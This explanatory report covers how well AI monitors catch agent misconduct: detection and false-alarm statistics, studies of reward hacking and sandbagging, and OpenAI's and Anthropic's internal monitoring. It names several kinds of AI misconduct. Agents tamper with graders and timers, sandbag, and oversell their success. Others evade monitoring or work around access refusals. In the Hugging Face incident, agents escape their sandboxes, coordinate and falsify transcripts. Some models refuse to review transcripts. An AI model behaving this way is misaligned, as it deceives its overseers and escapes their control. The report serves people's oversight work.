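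To test different parts of the design, the operator can run drills that stop an audit halfway through, withdraw one of the agent's permissions to see whether it reports "unable to assess", or block the usual reporting channel. The platform goes without a proper audit during a drill, so the operator should choose a quiet period and run a full audit afterwards.

How often to run drills depends on how long the operator is willing to rely on a broken alarm. If the alarm can break at any time and only a drill would reveal it, a break goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average with monthly drills. Weekly drills reduce that to three or four days and take a few minutes of someone's time.

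That someone should be a named person, since GitLab's backups went untested because nobody was responsible for them. The drills can also have a deadline. If the outside service hasn't recorded a drill for five weeks, it can remind the operator and a second person, in case the operator has left the company.

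## How well AI monitors detect misconduct in tests

To test whether a monitor recognises misconduct, researchers give it cases to which they already know the answers.

In most of these tests, people label agents' transcripts as misconduct or harmless. The monitor reads each transcript without its label and gives it a suspicion score, for example from 0 to 10. The researchers then choose a threshold, treat every score at or above it as an alert, and compare the alerts with the labels.

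Suppose a test contains 100 bad transcripts and 1,000 harmless ones, and a monitor's scores produce these invented results:

| Threshold | Bad transcripts flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged | Detection rate (d) | False-alarm rate (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 60 | 10 | 60% | 1% |
| 6 | 80 | 50 | 80% | 5% |
| 3 | 92 | 200 | 92% | 20% |

The monitor is the same in every row. Lowering the threshold from 6 to 3 catches 12 more bad transcripts but adds 150 false alarms. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flags everything detects 100% of misconduct.

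To compare monitors, researchers often fix the false-alarm rate, usually at 5%, and see which monitor catches the most misconduct. They also use AUROC, a single number that covers every possible threshold. It is the probability that a random transcript containing misconduct gets a higher score than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. However, AUROC includes thresholds that no operator would choose, such as one that flags half of all harmless sessions.

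A threshold also depends on the data used to set it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a detector that reads a model's internal activity and gives a score from 0 to 1. Its threshold is the score at which the detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases in a validation dataset, but that rate may differ on other data. If an owner sets the operations agent's threshold using routine household invoices, the agent may flag far more payments once the assistant starts booking a trip abroad.

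Harmless cases also matter when developers train a monitor. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded AI auditors for finding hidden behaviours in other models. Under two early reward schemes, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions they hadn't established. Having a judge compare pairs of investigations worked better, but keeping false alarms low also required training cases with nothing to find.

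### Reward hacking and sandbagging

The main tests cover two kinds of misconduct, reward hacking and sandbagging. In reward hacking, an agent gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend (OpenAI, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, 2025). For example, an agent that has to make a program faster might tamper with the clock instead. In sandbagging, a model deliberately underperforms, for example by hiding a dangerous skill during a safety test.

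OpenAI found that a second model could catch reward hacking by reading an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning the agent writes out as it works. Some agents stated their plans explicitly, writing "Let's hack".

In October 2025, METR released MALT, a dataset for testing such monitors (METR, 2025). It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts, of which 1,014 were harmless and 1,676 showed some behaviour of interest. METR tested its monitors only on the reviewed transcripts. METR presumes that the other 8,229 are harmless but estimates that about 6% of them, or roughly 490, are mislabelled. A monitor that correctly flagged those would appear to be raising false alarms.

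The reward-hacking examples are more realistic than the sandbagging ones. MALT has 103 transcripts in which agents tried to bypass or ignore a task's constraints without being told to. METR found no severe sandbagging that arose without instructions, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage or avoid tasks, then had another model remove references to the instruction from Claude's reasoning. In one transcript, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "Since I want to sabotage this task". Such an open statement is much easier to spot than a model quietly making the mistakes a weaker model would make, and METR acknowledges that many of the prompted examples are obvious.

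### METR's results in 2025

METR split each transcript into chunks and included the transcript's first five messages in every chunk to show the monitor what the task was. It asked the monitor for a score from 0 to 10 and a reason. The best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a 5% false-alarm rate, they caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR chose 5% because it estimated its staff could review about that many false alarms during an evaluation.

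Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor made sandbagging harder to detect. It made little difference for reward hacking, presumably because the cheating is visible in the code. But the reward-hacking comparison is weak because few of those transcripts included reasoning.

Some of the misses were basic. One agent that had to speed up a program replaced the computer's clock function so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. A comment in the code described the trick. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a score of 0 and said that the agent had made valid improvements without "mocking timers". An operator who read only this explanation would have had no reason to doubt it.

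A lower threshold wouldn't have caught this case, because the score was already 0. METR found that monitors rarely used the scores between 0 and 10, although GPT-5, the best monitor overall, used them more than the others did. If a monitor uses only the two ends of the scale, the operator can't catch much more misconduct by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms.

The figures are also imprecise. With 103 examples, a detection rate of 87% has a margin of error of six or seven percentage points, even if the examples are independent. METR didn't refine its prompt or adapt it to each model, and doing so might improve the results.

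### The 2026 study

Hall and Thompson repeated METR's tests for their newsletter, Free Systems, in October 2026. They used GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had also tested, and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

Newer models may not be the main reason for the improvement in catching reward hacking. *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, an OpenTools news article that appears to cover the same study, says that GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking. GPT-5 was also METR's best monitor in 2025, when it caught 87%. The two tests may have used different transcripts, since METR left about a third of its transcripts out of its public release, and with so few examples, chance could also explain part of the gap.

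Sandbagging detection barely changed. OpenTools gives a range of 71% to 81%, compared with METR's 78%. Some sandbagging may leave too little evidence in a single transcript for any monitor to detect it. METR suggests comparing an agent's performance across tasks, which could reveal that it does suspiciously badly on one kind of task.

In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving a programming problem. The agent realised that it shared a software library with the program that graded it. It edited the grading function so that its work would always pass, and wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would then accept every submission. Auditors missed some trickier cases and about a fifth of the sandbagging.

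Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept theirs close to METR's original so that the results would be comparable. Refusals also matter to operators, because a badly written program might record the missing score as zero and let the transcript pass. If an operations agent's model refuses to read a transcript, the verdict should be "unable to assess". An operator who upgrades a monitor to a newer model should check that the new model still reviews transcripts.

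The study also added a second dataset, which covers risky behaviour by agents doing ordinary work for users. This matters because MALT consists entirely of test tasks, and a monitor that can detect an agent tampering with a grading program may not detect one paying a fake plumber.

### Why most alerts can be false

A 5% false-alarm rate sounds low, but it applies to every harmless session, and there are usually far more of those than bad ones. Suppose that agents run 100,000 sessions, 100 of which involve misconduct. A monitor with a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 produces:

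- 100 × 0.8 = 80 true alerts
- 99,900 × 0.05 = 4,995 false alerts

Only 80 of the 5,075 alerts are real, or about one in 63. The monitor also misses 20 bad sessions.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of sessions that involve misconduct. The next table shows how the same monitor would perform at different base rates:

| Bad sessions in 100,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
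|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |

The middle row is plausible for some kinds of misconduct. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the AI research organisation Transluce. About 2% contained severe cases of an agent overselling its success, and about 2% contained severe cases of an agent evading monitoring. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it couldn't convert. Others falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work. Serious sabotage, which operators fear most, is presumably much rarer, so the top row may be closer to the truth for it.

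OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At a 5% false-alarm rate, that ratio would require about 3% or 4% of sessions to be bad.

Someone has to review all these alerts. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's reviewers handle roughly thirty summaries a week, and at that rate 5,075 alerts would take more than three years. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's system filters the material before people see it, but it shows why companies need such filters. On a smaller scale, the owner of a personal assistant that is checked 48 times a day would get two or three false alarms a day at a 5% false-alarm rate.

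Suppose a second monitor reviews the 5,075 alerts and keeps 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 72 real alerts and about 250 false ones. The share of alerts that are real rises sharply, to more than one in five, but missed cases also rise from 20 to 28. These figures assume that the harmless sessions that fooled the first monitor aren't especially likely to fool the second.

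Alternatively, the operator could raise the threshold. In the original example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08%, with no loss of detection, for half of the alerts to be real. MALT is too small to establish that a monitor is this good. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms on all 1,014 harmless transcripts that people reviewed, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean nearly 300 false alarms in the example. METR thinks monitors can be useful when people have time to review some false alarms, but that they need significant improvement when people can accept only a very small number.

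### Counting misconduct and catching it

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but that the models they tested don't seem feasible where it's very important to catch nearly every case. Both jobs use the same alerts, but an estimate can be corrected for errors without identifying each one.

Let p be the share of sessions that are bad and r the share that the monitor flags. The flagged sessions include the bad ones that the monitor detects and the harmless ones that it wrongly flags:

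r = pd + (1 − p)q

Solving for p gives:

p = (r − q) / (d − q)

If a monitor flags 80% of sessions with misconduct and 5% of those without, its overall flag rate can be used to estimate how common misconduct is, without checking which alerts are real. For example, if it flags 12.5% of all sessions, the estimated share with misconduct is (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.8 − 0.05), or 10%.

The formula is even more useful for tracking changes. If the share of flagged sessions falls to 10.25% the next month, the estimate falls from 10% to 7%. Calculating this drop doesn't require knowing the false-alarm rate separately, as long as d − q is right and neither rate has changed. The rates could have changed if the operator has switched to an agent that writes or works differently.

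But the formula works badly when misconduct is rare. In the example with 100 bad sessions, the monitor flags 5.075% of all sessions, barely more than the 5% it would flag if every session were harmless. If the operator believes the false-alarm rate is 4.9% when it's really 5%, the estimate more than doubles, from 0.1% to 0.23%, and if the operator believes it's 5.1%, the estimate is negative.

When misconduct is rare, it's better to have people check a random sample of the alerts. A sample of 500 would contain about eight real cases on average, which suggests around 80 among all the alerts. Dividing by the detection rate gives an estimate of 100 bad sessions. This estimate is rough, since the sample could easily contain five real cases or eleven, but it's much better than one based on 500 random sessions, which would contain no misconduct about 60% of the time.

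These estimates all depend on the detection rate being right. If the monitor catches only 40% of real misconduct, not 80%, the 80 real alerts imply 200 bad sessions rather than 100. Even an accurate estimate does little to help an owner whose assistant has just paid the wrong account.

### Why test scores may be too high

METR's main results compare misconduct with entirely harmless transcripts. In practice, a monitor also has to deal with agents that make honest mistakes. An assistant might wrongly report a payment as complete because it misread the bank's response, or it might do so to clear its task list, which is closer to reward hacking, and the two transcripts may look similar.

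*Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tests whether monitors can tell hacking from honest failure. It counts every attempt to exploit a known loophole as misconduct, whether or not the attempt raises the agent's score, and reports false alarms separately for honest failures and honest successes. A more capable monitor was better at making the distinction. The most capable one tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, received the same inputs as a smaller Llama model, so better evidence can't explain the difference.

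The study's main criterion is an AUROC of at least 0.70 and false alarms on no more than 20% of honest failures. This may be reasonable for a difficult research test, but it would allow too many false alarms at scale. If a tenth of the 99,900 harmless sessions in the earlier example were honest failures, a 20% false-alarm rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms from those alone.

The study also varies what the monitor can see. In one condition, the monitor gets only the task and the agent's final report. In another, it also gets a complete log of the agent's actions and their results, recorded by the host computer. A score from a test with a full log may not apply to a monitor that reads only final reports, so operators comparing published scores need to know what evidence each monitor had.

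*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) cites research finding that existing benchmarks may overestimate monitors' performance because they use relatively short transcripts and a limited range of hacks. When an agent works for hours, a monitor has to read much more harmless material and can more easily overlook one bad action. Monitors also score lower in tests when the agent they are watching tries to avoid notice.

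### Choosing a monitoring strategy

Most of these monitors read a transcript and give a score. More elaborate methods include interrogating the agent or having two models debate whether it misbehaved while a third judges. *No One Monitor Fits All*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, compares five strategies using five models and two types of task.

No strategy was best for every model and task. GPT-5 did well with direct monitoring alone. GPT-4o's AUROC rose by 0.31 with "blind debate", in which the judge sees the debaters' arguments but not the transcript. The maximum AUROC is 1, so GPT-4o scored at most 0.69 without the debate, which is poor for a monitor. The weaker GPT-4o-mini improved less, whichever strategy it used.

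Blind debate also had the highest average score across all the models, which is surprising because the judge has less evidence. The paper found that on reward-hacking tasks, the agent's reasoning could mislead judges who read the full transcript. Hall and Thompson report a similar problem from METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, where GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

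This doesn't mean operators should hide evidence from their monitors. A judge in a blind debate depends on the debaters to bring up what matters. If neither of them notices that the account number on an invoice differs from the one on the owner's list, the judge won't either. Debate also takes several model calls per case, which may cost more than using one better model. It makes sense for operators to test a few combinations on their own transcripts and to repeat the test after changing the model.

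### How companies test their own monitors

AI companies face an added difficulty when they monitor the agents they use internally, because they may have few or no real examples of the misconduct that worries them most, such as an agent sabotaging safety research. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic and OpenAI therefore use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions that a misaligned model might take. The companies then check whether their monitors flag these transcripts.

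The study looks at offline monitoring, which reviews an agent's actions afterward. It finds that what the two companies publish doesn't let outsiders judge how effective this monitoring is, and it identifies no other company that publishes anything about its offline monitoring.

Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer after later filtering. If, for example, a monitor flags 80% of attacks, a filter keeps 90% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of what they see, the company would respond to about 65% of attacks. Publishing only the 80% figure would be accurate but would mislead readers about how many attacks the company responds to.

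OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. GovAI points out that this reveals little if employees notice only obvious misconduct. If there were 60 bad transcripts and employees noticed only the ten most obvious, a monitor that caught only those ten would flag everything the employees flagged but detect just 17% of the bad transcripts.

GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of agents' outputs that they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. They should also report how long detection takes, because an 80% detection rate is much less useful if the alert comes a week after the damage. The synthetic attacks need to resemble what a misaligned agent would do, since otherwise the percentages are weak evidence of how well monitors would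 catch real attacks.

A monitor can score well on a test that feeds it realistic attacks directly and still miss misconduct in use, because the system that collects transcripts may not pass on every action. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring by researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, they found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

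## What monitoring has caught and missed in use

When agents do real work, nobody has labelled their sessions in advance, so it's hard to count what a monitor misses. The best evidence comes from two AI developers that monitor their own agents and from a break-in in July 2026 that OpenAI later reconstructed in detail.

### OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI's staff use AI agents to write and run code inside the company. The agents can read about the company's safeguards and, in some cases, try to change them. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes the monitor that OpenAI disclosed in March 2026. The monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, to read the whole session, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it assigns a category and a severity level and alerts staff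 to suspicious cases.

Those 30 minutes start when the session ends. If an agent works for four hours and does something harmful in the first ten minutes, the alert may come more than four hours after the act.

In five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were testing the system. No real session reached the highest level, which covers rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming, where an agent consistently pursues hidden aims.

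In one case, the monitor caught an agent that had received an "Access is denied" error, tried several ways around the restriction and disguised its attempts before settling on an approach that followed the rules. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made such incidents less common but didn't end them. Even a late review can be useful, because it lets the company fix the cause before the next session.

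But 1,000 alerts is a small number. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, it is one alert per 20,000 sessions. Zhang's study for Transluce found severe overselling of success in about 2% of real coding sessions, which would be 400,000 out of 20 million. The gap suggests that OpenAI sets a high threshold for a moderate alert, which usually means more misses. It doesn't prove that the monitor missed anything, because the agents and definitions differed and OpenAI may rate most overselling as low severity.

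### What "none" can establish

The monitor raised no alerts at the highest level, which could mean that no agent schemed or that the monitor can't detect scheming. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI can't yet confidently measure how often its monitor misses misconduct in real traffic.

Suppose that n sessions involved scheming and that the monitor had an independent chance d of flagging each one at the highest level. The probability of no alerts is then (1 − d)ⁿ. With a detection rate of 0.8, two such sessions would escape only 4% of the time, so the lack of alerts is good evidence that there weren't two or more. The evidence is weaker at lower detection rates:

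| Detection rate for scheming | Number of scheming sessions that would go entirely unflagged less than 5% of the time |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 or more |
| 0.5 | 5 or more |
| 0.1 | 29 or more |
| 0.01 | 299 or more |
| 0 | No number |

Even 299 sessions out of 20 million is about one in 67,000. Finding no scheming therefore shows that it was rare, unless the monitor misses almost all of it. That is plausible, because a scheming agent would try to avoid the monitor, and a trick that works once may work every time. The detection rate could then be close to zero, and five months without a detection would be little evidence that scheming was rare.

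OpenAI's monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes. This is some evidence that the monitor can detect misbehavior, although OpenAI notes that the test is easier than real use in several ways. The company could learn more by staging realistic scheming in ordinary traffic and counting how often the monitor rates it at the highest level.

The monitor also leaves out less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly in local or custom-built setups. That could still be nearly 20,000 sessions out of 20 million, and they aren't a random sample.

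OpenAI adds that the monitor flagged every session that employees had reported. How much this shows depends on the number of reports, which IT Brief UK doesn't give. If employees had reported ten sessions chosen at random from all the misconduct, a monitor with a detection rate below 74% would have had less than a 5% chance of flagging them all. With 100 reports, the same would be true of a monitor with a detection rate below 97%. But employees don't choose at random, and GovAI objects that they may notice only obvious cases.

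The perfect match shows that the monitor was running and receiving the sessions employees complained about. It doesn't measure how often the monitor detects scheming, because the monitor put none of those sessions in the highest category. Presumably, employees hadn't found any cases of scheming.

### Anthropic's layers

A risk report from Anthropic lists several kinds of monitoring that the company uses: informal monitoring by staff in ordinary use, automatic review of past sessions with its coding agent Claude Code, monitoring of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) and security monitoring. Layers help because they can examine different evidence. An agent whose reasoning looks innocent in the session review may still propose a suspicious code change or access something it has no reason to access.

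Since people read only about thirty summaries from the session review each week, its automated filters determine nearly everything they learn from it.

### What a hazard analysis found

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), the Oxford and SaferAI study that Help Net Security reported, looked for weaknesses in arrangements like these before a serious incident exposed them. It applied three methods from systems safety, which industries such as aviation and nuclear power have used for decades. The researchers modelled a generic AI developer using public documents, so their findings don't establish what any particular company does.

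One method treats the companies' published safety frameworks as a design and looks for missing parts. It produced about 50 items. The frameworks are fairly detailed about access controls and monitoring but much less so about who makes decisions. Four duties have no named owner in the public record:

- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model
- reporting incidents
- keeping the rules on access up to date
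- assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it every quarter

The companies may have assigned these duties internally. But California law requires developers to carry out the last one, so outsiders should be able to check who is responsible. The duty to pause a model matters most for monitoring, because without it an alert has no effect on the agent.

Another method is to look for ways a control can work correctly and still be unsafe, for example by acting too late. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough given how fast agents act. The problem gets worse when a company switches models before updating the monitor's rules. According to Help Net Security, the same thing can happen when staff get a model before anyone has finished testing it or built a suitable monitor.

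The remaining method is to look for small, reasonable adjustments that together create a hazard. For example, exceptions to access rules accumulate, and staff remove monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real. A rule for detecting scheming would be an obvious candidate for removal after five months without an alert, even though a rule for a very rare event should rarely raise one. Testing the rule with a staged case before deciding would be safer.

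Human review can also get worse gradually. Reviewers already tend to accept an agent's explanation of its own code. Help Net Security explains that as agents write more of the code and its tests, reviewers also come to judge what looks normal by that material. If an agent consistently misses a kind of error, the tests it writes can miss it too.

This part of the analysis assumes that people are doing their best under pressure, so it doesn't cover agents that actively work against their controls. A month after the paper appeared, OpenAI had to deal with hundreds of such agents.

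### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep them from reaching the internet or one another. Some got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' behaviour for METR. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board that the agents had created, and about 700 of those joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

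Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their records, but only about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls. The agents wanted to fool the scorer, and the falsifications the investigators found were small tests. News reports have given some of the figures imprecisely. In The Indian Express, Arora says that about one in five agents tried to tamper with their records.

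Altered transcripts are a problem for any monitor that reads them. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These statements are hard to reconcile without knowing more about how the two sets of records differ.

The METR investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the following account of the alerts relies on the company's own documents. OpenAI is fairly candid in them about its mistakes.

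OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had monitors reading agents' reasoning on many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI had also turned off safeguards used in its products so it could measure the models' full abilities. That left ordinary security tools, which could detect unusual network activity but not an agent's reasons for it.

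| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
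| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a service that supplied agents with software | Responders rebuilt the service, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had contained an attack by an unknown AI agent | The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
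| 20 July | Responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked new runs |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, although OpenAI had been the first to notice warning signs. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had disclosed and contained the attack five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Hugging Face also reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), although it didn't know which model was behind them. OpenAI doesn't report any alert from its own monitoring between 8 and 13 July, when the agents got back onto the internet and carried out the attack.

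The response on 5 July was competent by the standards of ordinary security work. Staff found the compromised service, took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, told the software's maker about the flaw and had a new version running early the next day. But they did not deal with the agents' behaviour, and the agents reached the internet again less than two days after the rebuild. The responders on 27 June had already linked the network scan to an improvised message board. If the leaders on 5 July had understood what that meant, they might not have restarted the evaluations so soon.

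The alert on 19 July led to action, but the first shutdowns came more than five and a half hours after it. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of a machine and created an administrator account. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some of the signs should have led to an earlier response. It also claims that its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That's plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, and no outsider has confirmed the claim. A page also doesn't guarantee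 a shutdown, as the alert on 27 June showed.

### Alerts and the authority to stop an agent

On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected the activity, and its alert reached people who correctly traced the activity to the evaluation. The agents carried on anyway, so the alert did not protect anyone.

The time an agent has to do damage is the sum of three delays: the time until an alert, the time until somebody decides to stop the agent, and the time until the stop takes effect. OpenAI began shutting down ExploitGym for good 22 days after the alert on 27 June, so an alert half an hour earlier would have made almost no difference.

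OpenAI's account doesn't make clear whether the on-call staff could have stopped the run themselves. The word "advised" suggests that the decision belonged to someone else. Or they may have had the authority but judged the activity harmless, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers. A company needs to decide who can stop a run, and which behaviour requires stopping it, before an alert arrives.

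Suppose the operations agent notices at 2 a.m. that the personal assistant has paid the wrong account, and texts the owner, who is asleep until 7. If the operations agent can only send messages, the assistant could keep paying the wrong people for five more hours. Letting the operations agent suspend payments until the owner replies may limit the loss to one payment. This is a sensible power to give a monitor because the owner can easily reverse a temporary suspension.

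It's worth pausing an agent after an alert when the chance that the alert is real, multiplied by the harm a pause would prevent, exceeds the cost of the pause. If pausing an evaluation costs $10,000 and would prevent a $10 million incident, any chance above 0.1% justifies it. Even the poor alerts in the earlier example, of which only one in 63 was real, would meet that threshold. If the harm were only $10,000, the same alerts wouldn't justify a pause, because the expected saving would be about $160.

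Stopping an agent can also be difficult. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff believed they had shut down all work involving the main model's family, but they then found another version, which they shut down on 29 July.

### What it costs to block actions first

The best way to avoid these delays is to review each action before it happens. OpenAI offers this in Codex, its coding product, where a second model reviews actions that need elevated permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. According to OpenAI, preliminary experiments on sessions from the break-in indicated that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

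Reviewing each action before it runs makes the agent wait. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports that four of 35 developers raised concerns about delays that build up across agents' components, since each added tool or layer can slow the response. The study doesn't measure the delay from a safety reviewer. If an agent takes 200 actions in a session and each review takes two seconds, the reviews add just under seven minutes. That may be acceptable for a long coding task but annoying for someone waiting for an answer.

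Wrongly blocked actions are probably a bigger problem. In a session of 200 actions, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per action would stop about 18% of harmless sessions at least once, if the errors are independent. A rate of 1% would stop 87%. If a person takes 30 minutes to clear each false alarm, even the lower rate adds an average of six minutes per session, and the wait could be much longer at night.

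Reviewing only the actions that could do serious harm reduces both the delay and the number of sessions stopped by false alarms. If five of a session's 200 actions qualify, the reviews take ten seconds, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per review stops about 0.5% of harmless sessions. But someone has to correctly identify which actions could do serious harm, and the operator still needs to review whole sessions afterwards to catch harm done in small steps.

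OpenAI gives no figure for how often its reviewer wrongly blocks harmless work, so the real cost is unknown.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. For models in the class of its newer Astra, it requires them for all tool use. This closes the gap that left the ExploitGym agents without a reasoning monitor, provided that the monitors receive everything the agents do.

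OpenAI has also changed what happens after an alert. On 27 June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring system finding something concerning, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI aims for responders to decide on a pause within about an hour of the monitor's finding, compared with the five and a half hours it took to begin the shutdowns on 19 July. It hasn't published results. It is also working on clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and on tools that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page. Automatic shutdown would remove the slowest step but would also wrongly stop more work.

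Anthropic has disclosed incidents of its own. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but it wanted to reflect its uncertainty. The more cautious rating is reasonable, but it doesn't by itself help anyone stop an agent faster.

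More incidents at OpenAI have come to light since 23 September. The Indian Express reports that the company has informed over 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity by its agents, and that it is using AI to search 50 petabytes of data for more, at a cost of over $500,000 a day. The article doesn't make clear how many of the incidents happened after the new rules took effect, so they aren't good evidence about whether the rules work.

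In one case, OpenAI had asked an agent to summarise public data on medical spending. When Australia's Medicare website refused it access, the agent tried another way in. By March, OpenAI's coding monitor had already caught an agent reacting to a refusal in a similar way, so a monitor can detect this behaviour, at least once the session is over.

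## Whether the monitor is independent of what it monitors

Suppose the assistant pays a forged plumber's invoice and the operations agent reports a pass. The operations agent may have found the invoice as convincing as the assistant did, because the two run on similar models. It may have noticed something odd but judged the assistant leniently. Or it may have believed the assistant's explanation that the plumber had changed banks.

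A monitor can share the watched agent's blind spots, favour that agent, or rely on the agent's own account. These three kinds of dependence need different remedies. For instance, switching to another company's model won't help a monitor that reads only what the agent writes.

### What shared blind spots cost

Suppose two monitors check the same payments and each misses 20% of the bad ones. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they tend to miss the same payments, they jointly miss more. Let m₁ and m₂ be the two miss rates and ρ the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both monitors miss exactly the same cases. By the definition of correlation:

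P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If each monitor misses 20% of bad payments, the square root is 0.16. With a correlation of 0.5, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%. That is three times the 4% that two independent monitors would miss.

If both monitors have the same detection rate d, the second catches a share d(1 − ρ) of what the first misses:

| Correlation between misses | Bad payments that both miss | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches |
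|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 16% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The formula also applies to an agent and its monitor when the agent makes honest mistakes. Suppose 20% of forged invoices fool the assistant and 20% fool the operations agent. An owner who tests the operations agent on a random set of forgeries will measure a detection rate of 80%. But only forgeries that fool the assistant lead to payments, and with a correlation of 0.5 between the two agents' errors, the operations agent catches just 40% of those. It would be better to test it on mistakes the assistant has made.

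### How similar AI models' mistakes are

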